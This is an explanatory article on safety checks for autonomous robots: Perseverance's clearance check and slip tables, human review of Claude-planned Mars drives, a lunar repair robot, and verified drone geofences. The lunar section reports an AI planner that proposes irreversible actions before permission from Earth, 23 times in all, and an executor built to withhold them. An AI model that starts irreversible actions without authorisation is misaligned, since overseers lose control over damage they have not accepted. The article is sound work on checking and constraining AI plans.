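In one simulated drive, ACE gave an upper bound of about 10 degrees for a pitch that was actually about 1 degree, because a large rock lay in one of the wheel boxes. The wheel never rolled onto the rock. Overestimates like this make the rover take detours or stop where a path exists.

The older software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity is even more cautious. It treats the rover as a point and roughly enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius. The rock under the belly in the example would block the route, because this model can't represent a rover straddling a rock. Otsu and colleagues compared the two approaches with an ideal planner that predicts exactly how the rover will settle. They simulated a Curiosity-sized rover driving to a point 20 metres away across flat terrain with randomly placed rocks, using 20 terrains for each rock density. The table gives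 the extra distance compared with a straight line.

| Ground covered by rocks | Enlarged obstacles | ACE | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33%, and only 40% of drives arrived | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15% | No drive arrived | 12% | Almost none |
| 20% | No drive arrived | 33%, with many more failures | 3% |

Rocks usually cover less than 15 percent of the ground in Jezero Crater, so ACE's extra caution looked acceptable there. The comparison may slightly understate the older method's performance, because the team used a reconstruction of it and not the flight software. ACE's caution leads to detours, but its check takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds per position on the type of processor Perseverance carries. That time is the same on any terrain, whereas an exact calculation takes longer as the ground gets rougher.

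With a perfect height map, the simulated rover always stayed within ACE's bounds. Otsu and colleagues also drove a real test rover, about the size of Spirit, for 130 metres in JPL's outdoor test area. In 1.26 percent of the samples, at least one value fell outside its bounds, by as much as 3.2 degrees of pitch or 1.2 centimetres of clearance, because of errors in the heights measured by the stereo cameras. When the team widened every wheel's height range by 15 millimetres at both the top and the bottom, roughly the largest height error they expected, no violations remained. That result comes from the same 130 metres, so it is weak evidence about rarer errors.

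### A learned ranking under the same veto

ENav cannot run ACE on every path it might take. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes a configuration in which each planning cycle starts with 1,694 candidate paths, each about six metres long. Each path combines one of 14 turns on the spot with two successive arcs, each chosen from 11 options. Checking one path takes 24 ACE runs of about 12 milliseconds each, or about 0.3 seconds in total. Checking all of them would take more than four minutes, even if the rover checked each shared stretch only once.

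ENav therefore first ranks the candidates by estimated time to the goal plus a penalty for rough ground, then runs ACE from the top of the list down. It stops once it has found an acceptable path and completed a set number of ACE runs (275 by default), and takes the best path that passed. But this ranking barely accounts for whether the rover will fit between the rocks, so in a dense rock field the fastest-looking paths may all fail the check.

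Daftry and colleagues replaced the ranking with a learned one. Their neural network uses the height map to predict how likely a collision is at each point for eight headings. They trained it on the results of ACE's checks, and it was 95.1 percent accurate on terrain outside the training data. Paths with a high predicted risk rank lower, and ACE still has to approve the path the rover takes.

The team tested this system, MLNav, in simulation on 1,500 terrains. On the harder ones, the average number of ACE runs per cycle fell from 377 to 283, and the share of drives that reached the goal rose from 69.9 to 72.5 percent. When the planner took the first path that passed, the number of runs fell from 216 to 90. The team also replayed two stretches that Perseverance had driven on Mars, one of them past a rock that engineers had deliberately left between the rover and its goal. On these stretches,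 MLNav needed 43 and 28 runs per cycle, compared with 284 and 271 for ENav.

No simulated drive broke a safety constraint, with or without the network. Every failed drive either timed out or could not find a path. With no violations in 1,500 runs, the risk of one is below 0.2 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence, on terrain like that in the simulations.

The design is a better reason for confidence than the count. If the network ranks a dangerous path first, ACE rejects it and the rover loses a fraction of a second. If it ranks a good path near the bottom, the rover searches for longer, takes a worse route or gives up. Neither mistake can make ACE approve a path it would otherwise reject. But this protects the rover only as far as ACE is right. If an error in the height map hides a hazard from ACE, the network may well rank the hazardous path first, because it uses the same map.

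Perseverance does not use the learned ranking. Daftry and colleagues ran the network in 125 milliseconds on a graphics processor that stood in for future spacecraft computers. On Mars, ENav still ranks paths by costs calculated from the terrain's shape, then runs ACE, the conservative clearance check that JPL calls the core of ENav's success.

ACE also does not check every drive. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of Perseverance's driving up to December 2025 was autonomous, but its table gives 75 percent for the mode in which the rover steers around hazards. The figures differ because they define autonomous driving differently. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) also counts drives on which the rover maps the terrain but follows the path from Earth regardless of the map.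 Those drives made up about 15 percent of the distance by September 2024. The onboard terrain check could overrule the route on about 76 percent of the distance, including drives in a rarely used mode that stops at hazards without steering around them.

### Raising the tilt limit

ACE compares its bounds with limits that people set, and in 2024 those limits began to restrict the rover's driving. At landing, ENav could plan for tilts of up to 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's poor driving in pure dune sand. That was enough for nearly all the driving on the crater floor. In March 2024 Perseverance reached steeper, rockier ground, and for two months ENav could not find acceptable paths over any useful distance. Human planners took over, but they could plan only as far as they could see in the images. Their drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 for ENav's.

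A team of planners, analysts and ENav's original developers reviewed the settings. They raised the planning limit from 16 to 20 degrees and cut the required belly clearance from 25 to 20 centimetres, after confirming that the rover did not need the extra five centimetres. The climb towards the crater rim began in August. The first two drives ended because ENav found no path, mainly due to the tilt. The team then ran thousands of simulated drives with a 24-degree limit, saw no loss of safety, and adopted the new limit on sol 1246.

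As on Curiosity, a monitor stops the rover if the measured tilt exceeds a separate limit, which stayed at 25 degrees. Verma and colleagues could therefore say that they had not increased the risk to the vehicle. But the gap between the planned and permitted tilt shrank from nine degrees to one, so a small error in the predicted tilt is now more likely to end a drive.

The team also changed the software itself, and the update reached Mars in August 2025. Some of the new features arrived switched off because engineers could not finish checking them in time. They had taken motors out of the full-scale test rover on Earth for a durability test.

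### Slip tables

After sol 1246, ENav no longer ran out of paths, but between sols 1251 and 1264 the soil caused excessive slip, which ended four out of five drives early.

ACE works with the shape of the ground, and soil affects its calculation only through the size of the wheel boxes. ENav's slip table lists the slip to expect at each tilt. Each box must cover every place its wheel could be after a step of about a metre. If the rover may lose 30 centimetres of that metre to slip, the box must extend at least 30 centimetres back. A larger box includes more rocks and hollows, so the bounds widen and ACE rejects more paths.

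The rover used a single table from landing until the autumn of 2024. The team then added others, calculated from Curiosity's slip measurements and Perseverance's first 1,250 sols, with different levels of confidence for each two-degree band of tilt. When the rover enters a stretch of uniform ground, planners use the slip it measures there to choose a table. A lower table shrinks the boxes on firm ground and prevents needless stops, while a higher one enlarges them on loose ground and allows a higher slip limit to match. The new tables allowed ENav's slip limit to rise from 60 percent to as much as 80.

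The table and the slip limit have to change together. If the monitor allows a slip of 0.8 but the boxes account for only 0.4, a wheel can stay within the limit and still land on ground that ACE never checked. Wheels can also exceed ACE's worst case because the boxes are based on confidence levels. Each box covers most of the slips measured at a given tilt, but an unusually slippery patch can still carry a wheel outside it.

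### Summerland Trail and Midtoya

These tables were first used on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that Perseverance climbed between 28 September and 21 October 2024 (sols 1283 to 1305). Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but elsewhere in the paper they date sol 1289 to 4 October 2024. The surface gave the wheels very little grip. The route planners had expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like soil that both rovers had crossed before.

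The new tables let ENav drive there with slip limits above 50 percent, but many drives still ended in slip faults. The planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the northern side of the hill and decided to head for them. To get there, they drove the rover across the slope, backwards, and finally backwards across the slope. They also widened the heading limits for the drives they steered themselves, because the rover kept turning as it slid. Once the rover reached firmer ground, it climbed to the top. The higher limits allowed longer attempts, but the change of route seems to have mattered more.

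At Midtoya there was no better route. The rover was trying to cross sand with small, loose stones to reach bedrock that interested the scientists. On slopes of around 20 degrees, its slip exceeded 94 percent. A higher slip limit would only have let the wheels turn for longer. The science team chose to go elsewhere.

### A protection switched off for sol 1347

Near the top of the rim, slip fell to manageable levels, but the rover had trouble measuring it because a 75-metre stretch of ground was almost featureless. Visual odometry succeeds in 99.83 percent of attempts across the mission, but it failed 34 times over three drives, on sols 1339, 1342 and 1347. Those drives accounted for 42 percent of all its failures up to December 2025. The first two ended in faults, the second after 21 failures in 50 metres.

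For the third drive, on 3 December 2024, the planners switched off the protection that stops the rover after too many failures. They replaced it with a weaker rule, written by hand into the day's commands, that visual odometry had to succeed at least once every 20 metres:

*always (distance commanded since the last successful measurement ≤ 20 m)*

Maimone and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 20 metres. First, according to the mechanical design specifications, the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned for that distance without moving it forward, so it could recover if the planners were wrong about the soil. Second, the previous drives had been on firm ground where the rover had little chance of sinking in, which made such a mistake unlikely. Curiosity's team had chosen the same distance for one of its driving modes.

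The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more texture and visual odometry worked normally again. At least one measurement presumably succeeded in the first 20 metres, since the drive continued past that point. The outcome supports the planners' judgement of that ground, but a single drive can't show how risky the rule would be elsewhere.

Both reasons concern sinking, but driving without visual odometry also makes the position estimate less accurate. At a slip of 10 percent, 20 metres of driving would put the estimate off by two metres, which matters near a no-go zone. ENav normally allows for this by keeping a running estimate of its position error. As the estimated error grows, ENav enlarges the no-go zones and shrinks the keep-in zones, until no permitted path is left and the drive ends.

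Since February 2026 the rover has been able to reduce this error by itself. It photographs its surroundings and matches them to an orbital map, using a fast commercial processor that it originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor's memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. On the first full run, on sol 1762, one attempt failed and the next two gave identical positions.

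### Predicting slip from pictures

Neither people nor a program that measures slopes and rocks identified Summerland Trail as hazardous. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict slip from the appearance of the ground, using images and measurements from about 500 sols and 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. For each point in an image, the network predicts a range of likely slip. The hazard score is the middle of that range or its width, whichever is larger, so ground where the network can't predict slip precisely also counts as hazardous.

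ENav adds the score to its map. It penalizes paths over hazardous ground and treats ground that scores above a set maximum as impassable, and ACE checks the remaining paths as before. On 35 sols held out of training, the network found about 70 percent of the points that the team classed as hazardous because of high slip or protruding rocks. There are few examples of high slip because Perseverance seldom slips badly, and collecting more would mean driving it onto dangerous ground.

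So far the system has driven only a test rover on Earth, mainly on flat ground among large rocks. Those drives show that the network can work with ENav on a real vehicle, but ENav could already detect large rocks. The team has not yet tested the system on a slope like Summerland Trail. If it missed loose soil there, the slip monitor would still have to stop the rover.

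## Checking plans written by AI models for Mars and the Moon

Perseverance's navigation software looks only 15 metres ahead, so whoever places the waypoints largely decides what terrain the rover will encounter. Human planners at JPL normally place them. On 8 and 10 December 2025, an AI model did most of this work, and engineers checked its plans before sending them to Mars. A lunar repair robot designed at Tsinghua University in Beijing also gets its plans from an AI model, but only after something has broken, when there may be no time for people to review them. Its software therefore checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

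### The December drives

JPL used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to plan a route for the Perseverance rover. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the inputs as high-resolution images from orbit and slope data from elevation models. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in them, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for its earlier rovers. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

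JPL slightly overstates the AI's role when it says the route was made "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, an annotated orbital image of the second drive, shows a short stretch at the start that the rover's drivers planned from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead.

The drivers also changed Claude's route. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route more precisely there. Anthropic describes the changes as minor but does not say how far any waypoint moved.

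The correction was minor, but it is informative because it concerned sand, and the onboard clearance check, ACE, cannot detect whether soil is firm or loose. The orbital images show nothing smaller than 25 centimetres, as Verma and colleagues note. The drivers improved the route because they had pictures that Claude lacked. A reviewer who saw only the orbital images might well have approved the original route.

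### What the digital twin checked

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin, a detailed simulation of this rover and its software. Anthropic describes it as the simulation the mission uses every day. JPL's everyday planning simulator runs the actual flight software on a terrain map, starting from settings the rover has sent back, and predicts how the rover will move and what messages its software will produce. A typical run takes about 20 seconds, so planners can revise and retest commands many times a day.

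The check covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values a rover reports about its own condition. JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic describes a broader purpose, which was to check the rover's predicted positions and find hazards along the route. These are different tests, since a command can be compatible with the software and still send the rover into sand.

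JPL and Anthropic don't say which of the variables had limits, what the limits were, or what the engineers did if a value exceeded one, so an outsider can't tell what a pass meant. The planners presumably compared the predicted tilt with the rover's limit, but neither organization mentions a threshold, a failed check or a rejected plan.

Half a million values from one simulated drive describe that drive in detail, but they don't show what would happen if the ground were softer than expected. If the terrain map is missing a rock, all the values describe a drive over the wrong terrain. Engineers can address this by repeating the simulation with different terrain and slip, as JPL did thousands of times before it raised Perseverance's tilt limit in 2024. The accounts of the December drives include no mention of repeated simulations like these.

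Perseverance also adjusted Claude's planned route as it drove. On NASA's map, the actual route departs from the planned one, and pale green boxes mark the keep-in zones that confined the rover's self-driving software. JPL's animation of the drive, *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, shows the rover repeatedly evaluating several possible paths. ACE still checked the path on board. A badly placed waypoint would therefore most likely have delayed the rover, unless it led onto ground that looked firm but wasn't.

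NASA did not specify in its caption who drew the keep-in zones. People normally draw them along with the waypoints. If Claude drew both the zones and the route, the same misreading of a patch of sand could have affected both.

JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. But in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (October 2026), Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, still described generative AI for proposing routes as something the team was exploring.

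### A robot that gets its plans on site

A review like JPL's requires a working link to Earth and people with time to check the plan. A robot that looks after an uncrewed base near the lunar south pole would sometimes have neither. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed and simulated such a robot in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. At their chosen site, Earth stays below the horizon for 13.4 days at a time. Equipment can fail in unforeseen ways, so an AI model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, works out the repair on the spot.

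Huang and colleagues assume nothing about the quality of these plans. They place a small program, the executor, between the model and the robot. The executor decides whether an action the model proposes may start now and, if not, what the robot must measure first. Unlike a backup controller, it doesn't steer the robot.

Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true for it to work as intended. The executor keeps a record of more than 350 facts about the base and the robot, and marks each as true, false or undecided. The record starts with surveyed facts, such as the positions of the equipment, and after that only measurements can change it. The executor doesn't update it from the base's inventory list, because items may have moved since somebody wrote the list, or from the AI model's output. If the robot can't tell whether an action worked, the executor marks the affected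 fact as undecided, even if it was known before.

An action is irreversible if the robot has no way of returning to the earlier state by its own reversible actions. At this base there are two. Pulling a module out of an energized unit permanently damages the connector, and cargo locks in place when the robot hands it over at its destination. The executor applies a different rule to each class:

- A reversible action may start unless one of its preconditions is known to be false.
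- An irreversible action may start only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

The rules differ in how they treat undecided facts. The robot may reach for a spare part where the inventory list puts it, because an empty shelf costs only some time. If a guess like this fails, the executor demands a measurement before the robot relies on the same fact again. The rule for irreversible actions is an invariant:

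*always (if an irreversible action starts, then each of its preconditions is known to be true)*

### The energized power module

A breaker trips and one of the base's power units goes dead. The AI model proposes a reset, and the executor allows it because a reset is reversible, although nobody knows why the breaker tripped. Three seconds later the unit trips again because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists one spare, but it is unusable. The remaining working modules are in energized units that supply less important equipment, and the robot needs permission from Earth to take one.

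In a simplified version, removing the module has three preconditions: the robot is docked at the unit, its gripper is empty, and Earth has given permission. Position measurements and a camera confirm the first two, but permission is undecided when the model proposes the removal. A rule that blocked the action only if a precondition was known to be false would let the robot pull the module out immediately.

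The executor withholds the action and looks for the least demanding set of measurements that would settle the open question. Here the only option is a request to Earth. The signal takes 4.27 seconds each way, including relays, and the flight controller has 300 seconds to decide, for a total of 308.5 seconds. Meanwhile, the robot can take the failed module out of the dead unit, which is reversible. If the flight controller agrees, the executor marks the permission as true and lets the robot remove the good module. If the flight controller refuses, the robot stops with the good module still in place.

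The reply must arrive before the Earth sets. If it sets 925 seconds after the start, the model must send the request within 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues simulated this version three times. In two runs the model sent the request in time, received permission and finished the repair. In the third it proposed the request after 723.5 seconds, and the executor ended the mission a tenth of a second later. The unit was not repaired, but the robot had damaged nothing.

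The connector breaks with or without permission, but permission ensures that somebody with authority has accepted the damage. Huang and colleagues therefore count an action as hazardous if it is irreversible and starts while a precondition is false. An approved removal doesn't count, even though it ruins a connector. A removal that starts before Earth replies doesn't count either if Earth would have agreed.

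### Three theorems and what they assume

All three theorems assume sound measurements, meaning that any definite answer from a sensor reading or a check after an action is correct. Huang and colleagues also assume that an action changes only the facts listed in its description, and that nothing changes between the last telemetry reading and the start of the next action. Otherwise, a unit could switch itself on just after the robot had read it as unpowered, and the robot would remove a module from an energized unit during an ordinary swap.

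Under these assumptions, the safety theorem (*Theorem 1*) guarantees that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition and no action that needs permission starts without it. This holds for any planner and any inventory list, however wrong. The proof follows a run step by step. The record is correct at the start because it contains only surveyed facts. Each later entry either comes from a correct measurement or is marked "undecided" and so cannot be false, which keeps the record correct. An irreversible action starts only if the record marks all its preconditions as true, so they are true in reality. The proof does not depend on the AI model, so engineers can test the sensors and leave the neural network unverified.

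*Theorem 2* is about the price. When preconditions are undecided, the executor solves a small optimization problem:

*minimise c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, such that the k measurements together settle every undecided precondition and each starts before its deadline*

Here *c* is the time a measurement takes. If the robot needs both permission and the label of a part, the request takes 308.5 seconds and reading the label takes 5.7. The executor makes the request first because the request has a deadline. The theorem gives a lower bound on the time that any equally careful policy must take before the action if it uses only the clock and the same kind of record. The executor reaches this bound unless some ordinary action would also reveal the answer. In the physics simulation, it reached the bound in 17 of 19 cases, each time by reading one label. In the other two, it had the robot put its cargo down, read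 the label and pick the cargo up again, which took more than 150 seconds, compared with a bound of 64.7.

*Theorem 3* is about finishing. It needs several more conditions. The planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists, such a plan must always exist, every action must have some chance of succeeding, and every fact except Earth's permission must stay measurable throughout the mission. Then every run ends, with probability one, either with the goal confirmed or in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. This is a stop together with a proof that no policy of the same careful kind could still carry out the blocked action during the mission. If no action fails, the run needs at most

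*N = 4P + 2S + X + 2*

rounds of planning, where *P* is the number of facts, *S* the number of possible measurements and *X* the largest number of outside changes. For the power repairs *N* is 1,523. The bound is very loose. When actions failed about as often as they did in the physics simulation, simulated missions took 4 rounds in the typical case and at most 25. With the success rate of actions halved, they took 16 in the typical case and at most 60.

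Theorem 3 does not apply to the robot as built, because nobody can show that an AI model always finds a valid plan. Theorem 1 still applies if the measurements are sound, so a poor model can waste time or give up, but it can't make the robot pull a module without permission.

### What happened in the tests

Huang and colleagues tested the executor in two ways, both only in simulation. In 58 "full-stack" runs, the AI model controlled a rover with an arm and cameras in a physics simulator with lunar gravity. The Monte Carlo trials, which are simulated missions with randomly drawn outcomes, were much simpler. They used an ordinary search program instead of the AI model and a table of facts and probabilities instead of the physics.

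They ran 21,000 trials per rule with reliable measurements. In some trials, they sabotaged the planner by moving an irreversible action to the front of the plan or deleting the measurements before it. In others, they falsified some or all of the entries in the inventory list. They compared their executor with a rule that requires confirmation before every action and a rule that acts on any assumption not yet refuted. The time in the table is the median from 27 full-stack runs per rule, divided by the time of the fastest successful run of the same mission under any rule.

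| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | Known true | Known true | None | 1.50 |
| Act on assumptions | Not known false | Not known false | About 7% | 1.13 |
| Huang and colleagues | Not known false, one guess per fact | Known true | None | 1.10 |

The two rules that led to no hazardous actions treat irreversible actions the same way, which is evidently why they were safe. Confirming everything else as well made the robot slower, mostly because it needed extra movements to reach places where it could measure. In 319 trials under that rule, the robot got stuck without knowing whether its gripper was empty or what it held. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but the rule forbade it to put anything down before confirming that the spot was free.

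The sabotage made little difference. It caused none of the false preconditions behind the hazardous actions taken under the assumption-based rule. In most cases, the robot had never checked the precondition. When a rule permits acting on assumptions, measurements only make a plan longer, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan usually leaves them out. Only 48 of the 1,938 unsabotaged plans with an irreversible action included a measurement before that action.

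In the 58 full-stack runs, the AI model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. Under the assumption-based rule, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous. Two were removals from an energized unit, and six were deliveries onto an occupied stand that left the cargo on the ground.

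Withholding a delivery usually delayed it by 5.7 seconds while the robot read a label. The delay is longer when the robot is badly placed to read the label. On one delivery, the robot had already picked up the cargo, so it had to put it back, read the label and pick it up again, which took about eight minutes. Theorem 2 covers the measurement but not the travel needed to make it.

The time ratio of 1.10 also leaves out the AI model's computing time, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock while the model was working. A planning call typically took 16 seconds, and all the calls in one run took about 12 minutes, compared with a typical mission time of 16.5 minutes. A slow model would not weaken Theorem 1, but it could easily miss the deadline for a request to Earth.

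Procedures written before launch are the established alternative to AI planning. Huang and colleagues tested two versions based on PLEXIL, a NASA language for such procedures. Neither completed any of the seven missions with an unforeseen fault or obstacle, while their AI-planned robot succeeded in 20 of 21 runs on these missions. Engineers were then shown six of the problems and spent between 39 minutes and almost four hours revising the procedures. After that, one version solved four of the six and the other solved all six. The procedures were better at routine work. Plain PLEXIL completed all seven routine missions, while the AI-planned robot failed in 2 of 21 runs and took more than twice as long on deliveries. An AI planner is worth using only if surprises are common or Earth is out of reach for long periods.

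### When the measurements are wrong

The assumption that measurements are sound did not fully hold in the full-stack runs. Of 5,537 sensor values, 40 (0.72 percent) disagreed with the simulation's true state. Label readings were wrong 0.57 percent of the time, and the camera that reports whether the gripper holds something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases. None of these errors led to a hazardous action.

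Huang and colleagues therefore ran more trials in which some of the measurements were wrong. At error rates between 0.1 and 2 percent, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. At 5 percent, there were hazardous actions in 2 out of 1,000 trials, and at 10 percent, in 4 out of 1,000. Hazardous actions were rare because most errors are harmless. An error can cause a hazardous action only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

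These trials drew every error independently, which is probably too optimistic. Near the lunar pole the sun stays low, and a long shadow across a label could spoil every reading of it in the same way, so a second look would repeat the mistake. Huang and colleagues kept the sun at a fixed height of 12 degrees and list low-angle shadows and correlated errors among the things to test next.

### What 21,000 trials without a violation show

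Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a violation, and the trials are independent. All *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has dropped to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p ≈ 3/n*

If the true probability were higher than this bound, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 1 in 20. For 21,000 trials, the bound is 3/21,000, or one in 7,000.

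The result depends on what one counts. Only seven of the sixteen missions call for an irreversible action at all; in the others the robot resets breakers or swaps modules in dead units. If the trials were spread evenly over the missions, as they seem to have been, roughly 9,200 of them could have gone wrong in the relevant way. The same calculation for the other clean records gives much weaker bounds:

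| Record without a violation | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo trials, sound measurements | 21,000 | 0.014% per trial |
| The same, only missions with an irreversible action | about 9,200 | 0.03% per trial |
| Monte Carlo trials, 2% of measurements wrong | 1,000 | 0.3% per trial |
| Full-stack runs | 58 | 5% per run |
| Premature proposals in those runs | 23 | 12% per proposal |
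| Perseverance's AI-planned drives | 2 | 78% per drive |

The last two rows use the exact equation, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases. Two successful drives are weak statistical evidence, so confidence in the December plans has to come from the review, the simulation and the rover's onboard limits.

The bound of 0.014 percent holds only for the simulated conditions, and it is an odd figure to quote even for those. The simulation guaranteed correct measurements and changed the world only in ways Theorem 1 allows, so under the theorem the probability of a hazardous action was exactly zero. A violation would have meant a programming error in the executor or a mistake in the proof. The trials are therefore a good test for bugs, but they can't measure how often real sensors would give a robot wrong readings.

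Real lunar ground would add further differences, because the physics simulator treats contacts as those between rigid bodies and so presumably leaves out wheels sinking into soil. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on reduced-gravity aircraft flights, where wheels had less traction and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same load. The review concludes that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether the benefits of such AI models on Earth carry over to conditions in space.

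Even within the simulation, the count of hazardous actions includes only those that Huang and colleagues defined as hazardous. They class picking up and putting down objects as reversible, on the assumption that the action works. The simulated robot dropped things in 10 of 196 attempts, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 runs ended with an item out of reach, but none of these losses counts as a hazardous action.

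## No-go zones for drones and driverless cars

Curiosity's zones are simple shapes, and the rover can stop at a boundary. A drone's no-go zone can be a polygon with many corners, and the drone may approach it at 10 metres per second. The software has to work out which side of the boundary the drone is on and react early enough to avoid crossing it. For driverless cars, no-go zones can also change overnight, as when road crews close a lane with a row of cones.

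### Inside or outside

Ray casting is the usual way to decide whether a point lies inside a polygon. The program draws a straight line from the point to infinity and counts the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

Suppose a U-shaped zone has corners at (0, 0), (12, 0), (12, 10), (8, 10), (8, 4), (4, 4), (4, 10) and (0, 10). A line straight up from a drone at (6, 2) crosses one edge, the floor of the notch, so the drone is inside the zone. A line up from (6, 7), in the notch, crosses no edges, so a drone there is outside. A line up from (6, −1), below the zone, crosses two edges, so a drone there is also outside.

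NASA's PolyCARP, a software library for calculations with polygons, uses this method. Suppose the drone is at (*x*, *y*) and an edge runs from (*x₁*, *y₁*) to (*x₂*, *y₂*), with *x* between *x₁* and *x₂*. PolyCARP calculates

*t = (x₂ − x₁)² (y₁ − y) + (x − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)*

and counts a crossing if *t* is zero or more. This is the height of the edge above the drone, multiplied by the square of the edge's width. The multiplication avoids a division without changing the sign. For the drone at (6, 2), the floor of the notch gives *t* = 32, a crossing, and the bottom edge gives −288, no crossing.

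The formula can fail when the line passes through a corner. In a diamond with corners at (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5), a line straight up from a drone at the centre hits the top corner, where two edges meet. The formula counts both edges, and two crossings would put the drone outside the diamond. A programmer can add a rule for corners, but computers round numbers, usually to about 16 digits. If the line passes very close to a corner, rounding can put it on the wrong side of one edge and the right side of the other. The result can then be wrong even for a drone far from any edge. Rounding can also change the sign of *t* when the drone is close to an edge, though the drone is then only a tiny distance from the other side.

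PolyCARP therefore shifts the polygon's corners by a small buffer distance when the line would pass too close to them. It also has separate functions for "definitely inside" and "definitely outside", so a drone very near an edge can satisfy neither. Before using a polygon, it checks that the corners are in counterclockwise order, that no two edges meet at a very sharp angle, and that edges that don't share a corner are at least the buffer distance apart.

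### A proved algorithm and its code

*The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes how NASA checked this library. The researchers wrote the algorithms in the language of PVS, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. They proved, for example, that the crossing function returns "true" exactly when the line meets the edge. Another theorem covers the function that finds the edge closest to the drone, which PolyCARP uses to suggest a way back after a violation. According to Narkawicz and colleagues, the mathematics is accessible to most engineers, but the algorithms distinguish so many cases that a person could easily overlook one.

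The proofs cover the main building blocks of ray casting but not the whole method. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that a full proof would be difficult, because it probably amounts to proving the Jordan curve theorem. This theorem says that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside, which looks obvious but is hard to prove. The proofs also assume exact numbers, whereas the code on a drone rounds them.

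The programmers translated the algorithms into Java, C++ and Python by hand. To check the translations, they generated 500 polygons with 200 test points each, many on or near corners and edges. They ran every case through both the code and the PVS version and compared the answers. Rounding makes exact agreement impossible, so where the two disagreed about whether a point was inside a polygon, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

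The comparison exposed four bugs:

- A loop in the Java code skipped the polygon's last edge. For a drone less than two metres from a correct exit point, the code suggested one almost 700 metres away.
- A similar loop in the C++ code skipped the last corner, so the program rejected some valid polygons.
- A function that should have returned the drone's own position when it found no way out returned a failed suggestion.
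- A test of whether the boundary turns right compared a vector with itself, so the answer was always yes.

The proofs were correct throughout, but they do not cover the translation, so none of them would have prevented these mistakes. Testing does check the translation, although even a hundred thousand test points can miss a bug. The third bug was found only because the test set included a polygon that PolyCARP's own checks would reject. After the corrections, the final run found no failures. A later paper, cited in Humphrey and Muñoz's *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, addresses the rounding problem with a provably correct floating-point version.

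Humphrey and Muñoz looked for mistakes one level higher, in ICAROUS, NASA's experimental software for autonomous drones. PolyCARP is part of ICAROUS, and another module decides when each of the others takes over. The module that starts the flight plan after take-off was not starting as it should, and the developers had added code to start it by hand. Using a model checker, Humphrey and Muñoz found that it was waiting for the mission status to become "flight", but no part of the program ever set that status. When they fixed this in their model, the module restarted repeatedly. After the next fix, they found that a more urgent module could interrupt it without letting it shut down properly. The corrected software passed 43 of the team's 44 tests. None of these errors concerned the fence, and the model left the fence module out, but a similar error could keep a drone from acting on a correct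 fence warning.

### Slowing down before the fence

A program that only detects a crossing raises the alarm too late. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, instead limit how fast a drone may approach the boundary. If it closes on the fence at speed *c*, the distance it needs is

*d = cΔ + 2σ + c²/(2a)*

The first term is the distance the drone covers before its next position reading, where Δ is the time between readings. The second allows for position error, where σ is the error's standard deviation. The third is the braking distance at a deceleration of *a*. Solving for *c* gives the highest permitted closing speed at any distance.

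Suppose a drone updates its position every 0.2 seconds, has a position error of 1 metre and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres from the fence, the equation becomes *c*² + 1.2*c* − 48 = 0, so the drone may approach at up to 6.4 metres per second. At 20 metres the limit is 9.8, and at 5 metres it is 3.7. At 2 metres the limit is zero, because the position error alone could account for the remaining distance.

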